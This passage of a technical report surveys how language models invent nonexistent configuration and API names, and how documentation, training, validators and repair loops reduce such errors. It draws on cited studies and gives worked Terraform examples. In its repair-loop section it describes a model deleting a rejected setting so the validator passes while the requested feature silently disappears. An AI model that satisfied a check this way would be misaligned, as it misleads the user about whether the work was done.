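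Miranda-Pena and colleagues had less success with Python. They built their rules automatically from the libraries' documentation and applied them to three small open models. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without the rules, then with them. Library errors again include wrong data types.

| Tasks | Model | Responses with library errors | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Gemma 2 2B | 10.4% → 12.6% | 5.9% → 6.3% |
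| DS-1000 | Granite 3B | 10.4% → 6.7% | 8.9% → 6.5% |
| DS-1000 | Qwen3 8B | 6.7% → 6.6% | 34.2% → 29.9% |
| ODEX | Gemma 2 2B | 5.4% → 4.8% | 23.5% → 20.8% |
| ODEX | Granite 3B | 8.9% → 8.2% | 18.0% → 18.6% |
| ODEX | Qwen3 8B | 6.0% → 4.4% | 33.2% → 28.3% |
| BigCodeBench | Gemma 2 2B | 22.2% → 18.1% | 10.0% → 11.5% |
| BigCodeBench | Granite 3B | 18.4% → 21.2% | 16.0% → 12.7% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen3 8B | 7.6% → 8.2% | 40.9% → 38.5% |

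Library errors fell in six of the nine cases, but so did the number of correct responses. The rules could not prevent every library error because they missed calls to directly imported functions, as in the `CountVectorizer` example, and the documentation often left out data types. They also blocked some correct code that the documentation did not cover. The average response took 35 seconds instead of 22.

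In one of the paper's examples, the model used permitted parameter names but still got the task wrong. The task was to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart with a line from each point to an axis. Without the rules, the model used the parameter `use_line_collection`. The paper calls this parameter imaginary, but older versions of the plotting library accepted it, so the name is outdated. With the rules, the model used three real parameters that set the style of the lines and markers. The chart was still vertical because neither answer included the parameter that controls orientation.

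### Training on checked examples

Another approach is to teach the model the schema in advance. *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* describes a May 2026 experiment in which a large model wrote Kubernetes files and the researchers discarded any that failed a series of checks. One check rejected any file that used a name not in the Kubernetes 1.30 schema. The researchers then trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on files that passed and tested it on 200 more requests.

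| Training examples | Instructions and length limit | Files that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Standard, 512 tokens | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | Standard, 512 tokens | 78.5% |
| 1,000 | Strict, 768 tokens | 91.0% |
| 1,200 | Strict, 768 tokens | 91.5% |

Doubling the training examples did not help. The big improvement came from telling the model to write only the file and allowing it enough output length to finish, which suggests that many earlier failures were stray explanations or cut-off files. Adding the last 200 examples, which targeted known mistakes, fixed one more file.

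The experiment does not show how much the training helped, because the researchers did not report results for the untrained model. The test requests also came from the same source as the training examples, so results on real administrators' requests could be worse. The best version took about five hours to train on a laptop, so a company that cannot send its configuration to an outside service could still use the method.

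Training also ties the model's knowledge to one version of Kubernetes, so the model may need retraining when Kubernetes changes. Written instructions are easier to update. Jouini had GPT-5.4 study Qwen's failed Terraform files and write rules to prevent similar mistakes. One rule addressed misplaced names by explaining which block a messaging service's monitoring settings belong in. With these rules and the index of passages, validation failures fell from 66 to 57. Most of the tasks used to develop the rules also seem to have been in the final test, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

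### Old versions, gaps and long pages

Documentation for the wrong version can cause the mistakes it is meant to prevent. Nekrasov and colleagues used pages for version 5.90 of the AWS provider, while Jouini tested files against version 6. A model that reads the older pages may copy a name that the newer version has removed, and a link to an official page would make the answer look more reliable. Pages that are too new describe settings that the user's version does not have yet. The safest source is the schema or help text from the user's installation.

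Gaps in the documentation or schema matter more for constrained decoding than for retrieval. If a retrieved page omits a real flag, the model may still produce it from its training data, but a model restricted to listed flags cannot. Althoubi's help-text checker, for example, rejected 10% of valid commands because its lists lacked real flags. A decoder restricted to those lists could not have written those commands.

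Long pages have to be truncated, which can remove the relevant line. Jain and colleagues kept only the first 5,000 characters of each page and assumed everything necessary came before that point. A manual that lists its flags alphabetically could lose half of them this way. Splitting the manual into passages avoids this, but the search then has to find the right passage as well as the right program.

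Even a complete documentation page may not stop a model from inventing a feature. When Li and colleagues built KaliBench, the model that wrote the commands had each tool's manual and still made up options. A complete schema gives firmer evidence that a setting doesn't exist, because it lists every valid name for that version, but the assistant still has to look for the name and tell the user that it isn't there.

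## How well do validation and repair catch what is left?

Even with documentation in the prompt, models write some names that don't exist in the software. A validator can catch many of these before anyone applies the configuration, and a repair loop lets the model try again. In Jouini's Terraform tests, repair removed about half of GPT-4o's remaining failures and a third of a small model's.

### One round of repair

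Suppose a user asks for a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud that keeps old versions of every file, and the model writes this:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket        = "example-reports"
  keep_versions = true
}
```

`keep_versions` is an invented name. The program that runs the loop saves the file and calls `terraform validate`, which rejects it:

```
Error: Unsupported argument
  on main.tf line 3, in resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports":
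An argument named "keep_versions" is not expected here.
```

The program sends this message to the model and asks for a corrected file. A model that knows the provider well will remove the line and add a second resource:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket_versioning" "reports" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  versioning_configuration {
    status = "Enabled"
  }
}
```

The new file passes and the loop ends. A model that lacks information about this resource type may try `retain_versions`, get the same message and keep trying other names until it runs out of attempts.

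It may also just delete the line. Terraform then accepts the file and the loop counts it as a success, but the bucket keeps no old versions.

### What three retries achieved

Jouini's loop ran three checks in order. Terraform validated the file and then worked out what the file would create. A policy check then compared the result with rules written for that task. If a file failed, the model received the error and could try again up to three times. Both models could also look up documentation.

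| Outcome for 186 tasks | GPT-4o, one attempt → with retries | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, one attempt → with retries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 131 → 157 | 85 → 117 |
| Failed validation | 27 → 8 | 66 → 43 |
| Failed planning | 19 → 7 | 14 → 9 |
| Failed the policy check | 9 → 14 | 21 → 17 |

With repair, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 70.4% to 84.4%, and Qwen's from 45.7% to 62.9%. The starting rates come from the run that used an index of short passages, but elsewhere the paper lists the documentation server as the source for the repair run. Qwen's rate with the server was 42.5% before repair, so its gain may be slightly larger.

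Most of GPT-4o's gain came from the first retry. It completed 83% of the tasks within two attempts, and only two or three more in the third and fourth attempts combined. Retries also took time, especially for Qwen, whose average rose from 36 to 203 seconds per task.

Invented properties were still the largest group of Qwen's failures after repair, at 27 of 69. Jouini attributes this to Terraform's error message, which identifies the wrong name but doesn't give the right one. Terraform suggests a name only when a valid one has a similar spelling, and `aws_s3_bucket` accepts nothing spelled much like `keep_versions`. Qwen could have searched the documentation for the right name, but evidently it often failed to find or use it.

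A repair loop could add the missing information to the error message by listing the names that the block accepts. A program can take these names from the schema, and in the tests of cloud functions, a list of arguments helped more than any other part of the documentation.

GPT-4o failed the policy check more often after repair because more of its files reached that check. In 11 of those 14 cases, the file passed once Jouini put the policy's text in the prompt. The rules required labels that the task had never mentioned, such as a bucket named `example`, so these failures were faults in the test. Jouini also attributes the seven remaining planning failures to the test setup.

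### Why some loops need many more attempts

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, found much slower progress. They gave six models 153 tasks for CloudFormation, Amazon's own counterpart to Terraform. Their loop checked each file's format and schema, then tried to create the resources in an empty Amazon account. The table shows the share of tasks that had passed all three checks after a given number of attempts:

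| Model | 1 attempt | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Average of all six | 24.6% | 51.6% | 70.7% | 74.8% |

The tasks were harder than Jouini's. The reference files averaged 155 lines, compared with 42 in the benchmark that Jouini updated, and creating real resources exposes errors that Terraform's checks can miss.

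For the first two failures at each stage, the loop reported only which stage had failed. After that, it gave the model the full error message. The vague messages raised success by 5 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and the full messages raised it by a further 28 to 51. The comparison is uneven because each stage allowed twice as many attempts with full messages as with vague ones.

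When the full messages didn't help either, a cloud engineer who could see a correct file told the model what to do, for example "Add CidrBlock: 10.0.0.0/16 to the VPC resource". With this help, every model passed more than 90% of the tasks within 25 attempts, though an administrator who already had a correct file wouldn't need the model. The result supports Jouini's explanation, since the engineer, unlike the validator, supplied the right answer.

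Unexpected properties made up 6.4% of all errors, second to parameters without a value. This group again mixes invented names with real ones from other Amazon services, and each recurrence of an error counts separately.

When the model saw only its latest file and the latest error message, it would fix one fault and reintroduce another that it had already fixed. With the whole conversation in the prompt, Claude 3.5 needed an average of 4.55 attempts instead of 5.41. An administrator who pastes error messages into a chatbot by hand is therefore better off staying in the same conversation.

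### Telling the model what is missing

Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, tested repair on a newer model. They collected 10,000 real Kubernetes files and asked six models to fix the security faults in them. These faults were risky or missing settings, not invented names, so the results say little about how often a model can replace an invented name. They do show how much the wording of the request matters. These are the figures for GPT-5.4:

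| What GPT-5.4 received | Faults corrected |
|---|---|
| The file alone | 44.4% |
| The file and the type of fault | 89.9% |
| The same, with a description of the fault | 90.6% |
| The same, with a rule-based program that enforces the schema | 98.6% |

A repair counted as successful if the file matched the Kubernetes schema and three scanning tools no longer found a fault. Naming the fault doubled the success rate, probably because a label such as "Missing NetworkPolicy" almost gives the solution, while "Not expected here" gives no hint of it.

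The rule-based program, Kubecurity, runs before and after the model. It fills in required fields, converts values to the right type and removes anything the schema doesn't allow. Automatic removal is risky with invented names. If a model writes the invented setting `disallowRoot: true`, Kubecurity should delete the line. The file is then valid, but the program it configures lacks the intended protection. The scanners might flag the missing real setting, but they only check for common security faults. They wouldn't detect the loss of a line meant to make a website faster.

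Repairs also introduced new faults. GPT-5.4 added 392 without Kubecurity and 79 with it, although the 392 may be wrong. For five of the six models, the paper reports identical counts of new faults for two different experiments, which looks like a copying error.

### Does repair work on Python code?

Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked o3-mini to fix Python programs that had failed, with or without a report from a static analysis tool. Many more programs ran afterwards, but few of the newly running ones gave the right result. On DS-1000, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, while the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. Adding the static tools' reports usually did not improve on o3-mini alone, perhaps because the tools missed so many of the errors.

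The paper concludes that "imaginary features" resist repair, because their share of the remaining errors hardly fell in most cases. That conclusion is too pessimistic for BigCodeBench, since a share can stay the same while the number of errors drops. Before repair, 49.4% of Gemma 2 2B's programs failed to run, and 44.9% of those failures were library errors. After repair, 22.5% failed to run, and 42.7% of those failures were library errors. Multiplying these rates shows that library errors fell from about 22% of all programs to 10%. The same calculation shows a drop for all six models, though the drop is small for the three larger models.

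The ODEX results support the paper's conclusion. Library errors rose from 24–31% of the small models' failures to 47–51%. The drop in other errors seems too small to explain the increase, so the repairs may have introduced new library errors.

### A checker for software that hides its errors

Validation is harder when the software raises no error for an invented name. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* with PyAether, a Python library for controlling chip-design software. PyAether can appear to offer functions that don't exist, so an AI agent may call one, see no error in its own test and submit code that fails later.

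Their checker reads the finished code without running it and looks for four mistakes that are easy to recognise from the documentation: non-existent functions, wrong parameter names, values of the wrong type, and code that hides error messages. It reports any it finds to the agent, which can fix them before submitting.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview solved 87.3% of 158 tasks with the checker and 81.0% without it, a difference of about 10 tasks. The researchers ran each version once, so chance may account for part of the gain. They also didn't separate repairs of invented names from repairs of other mistakes.

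The checker raised no alarms on the 158 reference solutions, whereas Althoubi's help-text checker rejected 10% of valid commands. Looking only for clear mistakes probably keeps false alarms down but may let other errors through. Liu and colleagues warn that the absence of false alarms was shown only for this set of solutions. Even if the set were a random sample of correct programs, the actual false-alarm rate could be almost 2%.

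### A valid setting can still be the wrong one

Five models failed 111 times using Liu and colleagues' full system, which included the checker. In 54.1% of these failures, the program ran without an API or type error but produced the wrong result.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between valid and useful files in their CloudFormation study. Of the files that passed the schema check, 42.7% failed to deploy. They also checked the models' final files for 51 tasks against an engineer's list of required resources and settings, and only 25.2% of the files included everything on the list. Some requests were ambiguous, so a file could depart from the list and still be reasonable.

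A repair loop can't correct these files because it has no error message to send to the model. The same is true when software ignores unknown names. For example, the JavaScript function `fetch` has no `timeout` option, so if the model writes `{ timeout: 5000 }`, the code runs without an error and the loop stops after one attempt.

Repair can also hide a problem that the original error would have revealed. An administrator who sees `keep_versions` rejected knows that something is wrong with the versioning, but one who sees only the repaired file may not. A repair loop should therefore list every setting it removed or replaced, so the user can check whether the final file still does what they asked.

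### What software makers can do

The most useful change is for software to reject unknown names, or at least to offer a strict mode like the one in Kubernetes, because without an error, administrators and repair loops have nothing to act on.

An error message can also suggest a valid name. Programs usually choose the one that requires the fewest edits, meaning letters changed, added or removed. This works well for typing mistakes, such as `replica` for `replicas`, but less well for inventions. The invented systemd option from an earlier example, `ProtectNetwork`, is five edits away from `PrivateNetwork`, the option the user needs, but also five away from `ProtectClock`, which stops a program from setting the computer's clock. A suggestion based on spelling could send the user to either one, so it helps to print a short description next to the name.

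Makers can also publish a schema that a program can read. Poehnelt, in *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*, describes a command-line tool designed for AI agents to use with Google's office software. The command `gws schema drive.files.list` prints the parameters and types for one Google Drive function. The tool gets them from Google's description of the service, so they don't go out of date as a copied manual would. It also has a `--dry-run` flag that checks a request without sending it.

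Plain help text may be enough for a program with ordinary flags. Microsoft's *Don’t rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026) reports a test with `podctl`, a made-up program whose flags the models could not have learned in training. Five models each had to set up the same two services five times, with more than 30 values to fill in. All 25 attempts succeeded when the models could use flags listed in the help text. When they had to put everything into one block of JSON, 20 of 25 succeeded, and the average cost per task was 4 to 11 times as high because of retries.

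This contradicts Poehnelt's advice to let agents send JSON, but invented names don't seem to have been the main problem with JSON. In at least three of the five failures, the model wrote the right JSON but couldn't pass it through PowerShell with its quotation marks intact. For the one model that Microsoft tested on both shells, JSON cost only 1.5 times as much as flags in Bash. The test covered a single task, but it suggests that even small models can use an unfamiliar program correctly if they read its help text first.

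### Should makers add the names that models guess?

Some software makers have gone further and turned invented names into real ones. In *Software Survival 3.0*, Steve Yegge describes doing this with Beads, a command-line task tracker for coding agents. Whenever he saw an agent try something that Beads didn't support, he added it. After four months, Beads had more than 100 subcommands, with many aliases and alternative forms. He reports that "nearly every guess by an agent is now correct", but gives no measurements. The idea came from attackers who register web addresses that models invent.

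The database company Instant added a `tx.create` function because models kept writing it, according to Nikita Prokopov's blog post *Gaslight-driven development*. The existing function, `tx.update`, could already both create and change entries.

Prokopov argues that a model's guess is often the most obvious name, because the model has seen so many other APIs. Human newcomers would probably try the same name, but they tend to blame themselves when it fails, and the maker never hears about it. Yegge argues that agents waste effort on errors and retries, and soon abandon a tool that keeps rejecting their commands. Adding the guessed name to the software also makes old answers work, including those people have already copied into scripts and forum posts.

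However, every added name adds maintenance, and users who find several commands that do the same thing have to work out whether they differ. The next generation of models may produce different names, and two models may use the same name for different things. Prokopov also notes that the method fails for software that does something new, because models will produce names that fit the old way of doing it.

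The meaning of a name matters more than the number of names. `tx.create` was a safe addition because Instant could already create entries. Its developers still had to decide what happens if the entry already exists, since some users will expect an error and others an update. When the feature is missing, adding a name is not enough, so Holovaty had to build the missing feature at Soundslice.

Makers can get much of the benefit without a new command by recognising common wrong guesses and answering them with the right name. The fictional program `logfetch` might print this:

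```
Unknown flag: --no-verify-ssl
To turn off certificate checks, use --insecure
```

This gives both a repair loop and an administrator the information that Terraform's message lacks. It also works when the feature doesn't exist, because the message can include that fact.

### A checking routine for administrators

An administrator can check a suggested setting in five steps. Asking the assistant whether the setting is real does not replace these steps, because the assistant may repeat its mistake.

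1. **Find the version.** Check what is installed on the machine that will run the command, and tell the assistant.
2. **Look up the name.** Use the help text, manual or schema from that installation, and check where the name belongs as well as its spelling. Read the description to see whether the setting does what you want. A missing name is a reason to investigate, since help text can leave out real flags.
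3. **Run the validator.** If it rejects the name, find the right one. Don't just delete the line to make the error go away.
4. **Do a dry run.** Many tools can show what they would change without changing it. Look for the change you asked for, as well as for changes you didn't expect.
5. **Apply the change and read the setting back.** If the running software can report the value it is using, ask for that. Looking at the file again only shows what you typed.

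These commands carry out the steps for four of the programs discussed earlier, using `app` as an example name:

| Step | SSH server | systemd | Kubernetes | Terraform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | `ssh -V` | `systemctl --version` | `kubectl version` | `terraform version` |
| Name | `man sshd_config` | `man systemd.exec` | `kubectl explain deployment.spec` | `terraform providers schema -json` |
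| Validator | `sudo sshd -t` | `systemd-analyze verify app.service` | `kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f app.yaml` | `terraform validate` |
| Dry run | None | None | `kubectl diff -f app.yaml` | `terraform plan` |
| Read back | `sudo sshd -T` (file only) | `systemctl show app.service` | `kubectl get deployment app -o yaml` | The cloud provider's own tools |

`sshd -T` reads the configuration file and prints the resulting settings, including defaults. It doesn't check the running server, which may keep using older settings until it is restarted.

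In the bucket example, `terraform validate` would accept the file after the model deleted `keep_versions`. The dry run would show a new bucket but no versioning resource, and it is easy to overlook that the resource is missing. The last step would reveal the problem, because `aws s3api get-bucket-versioning --bucket example-reports` prints nothing if nobody has ever turned versioning on.

For a setting that protects something important, the administrator should also test what it does. For example, they can try to reach the network from inside the program after setting `PrivateNetwork=yes`, or restore a file after changing a backup setting.
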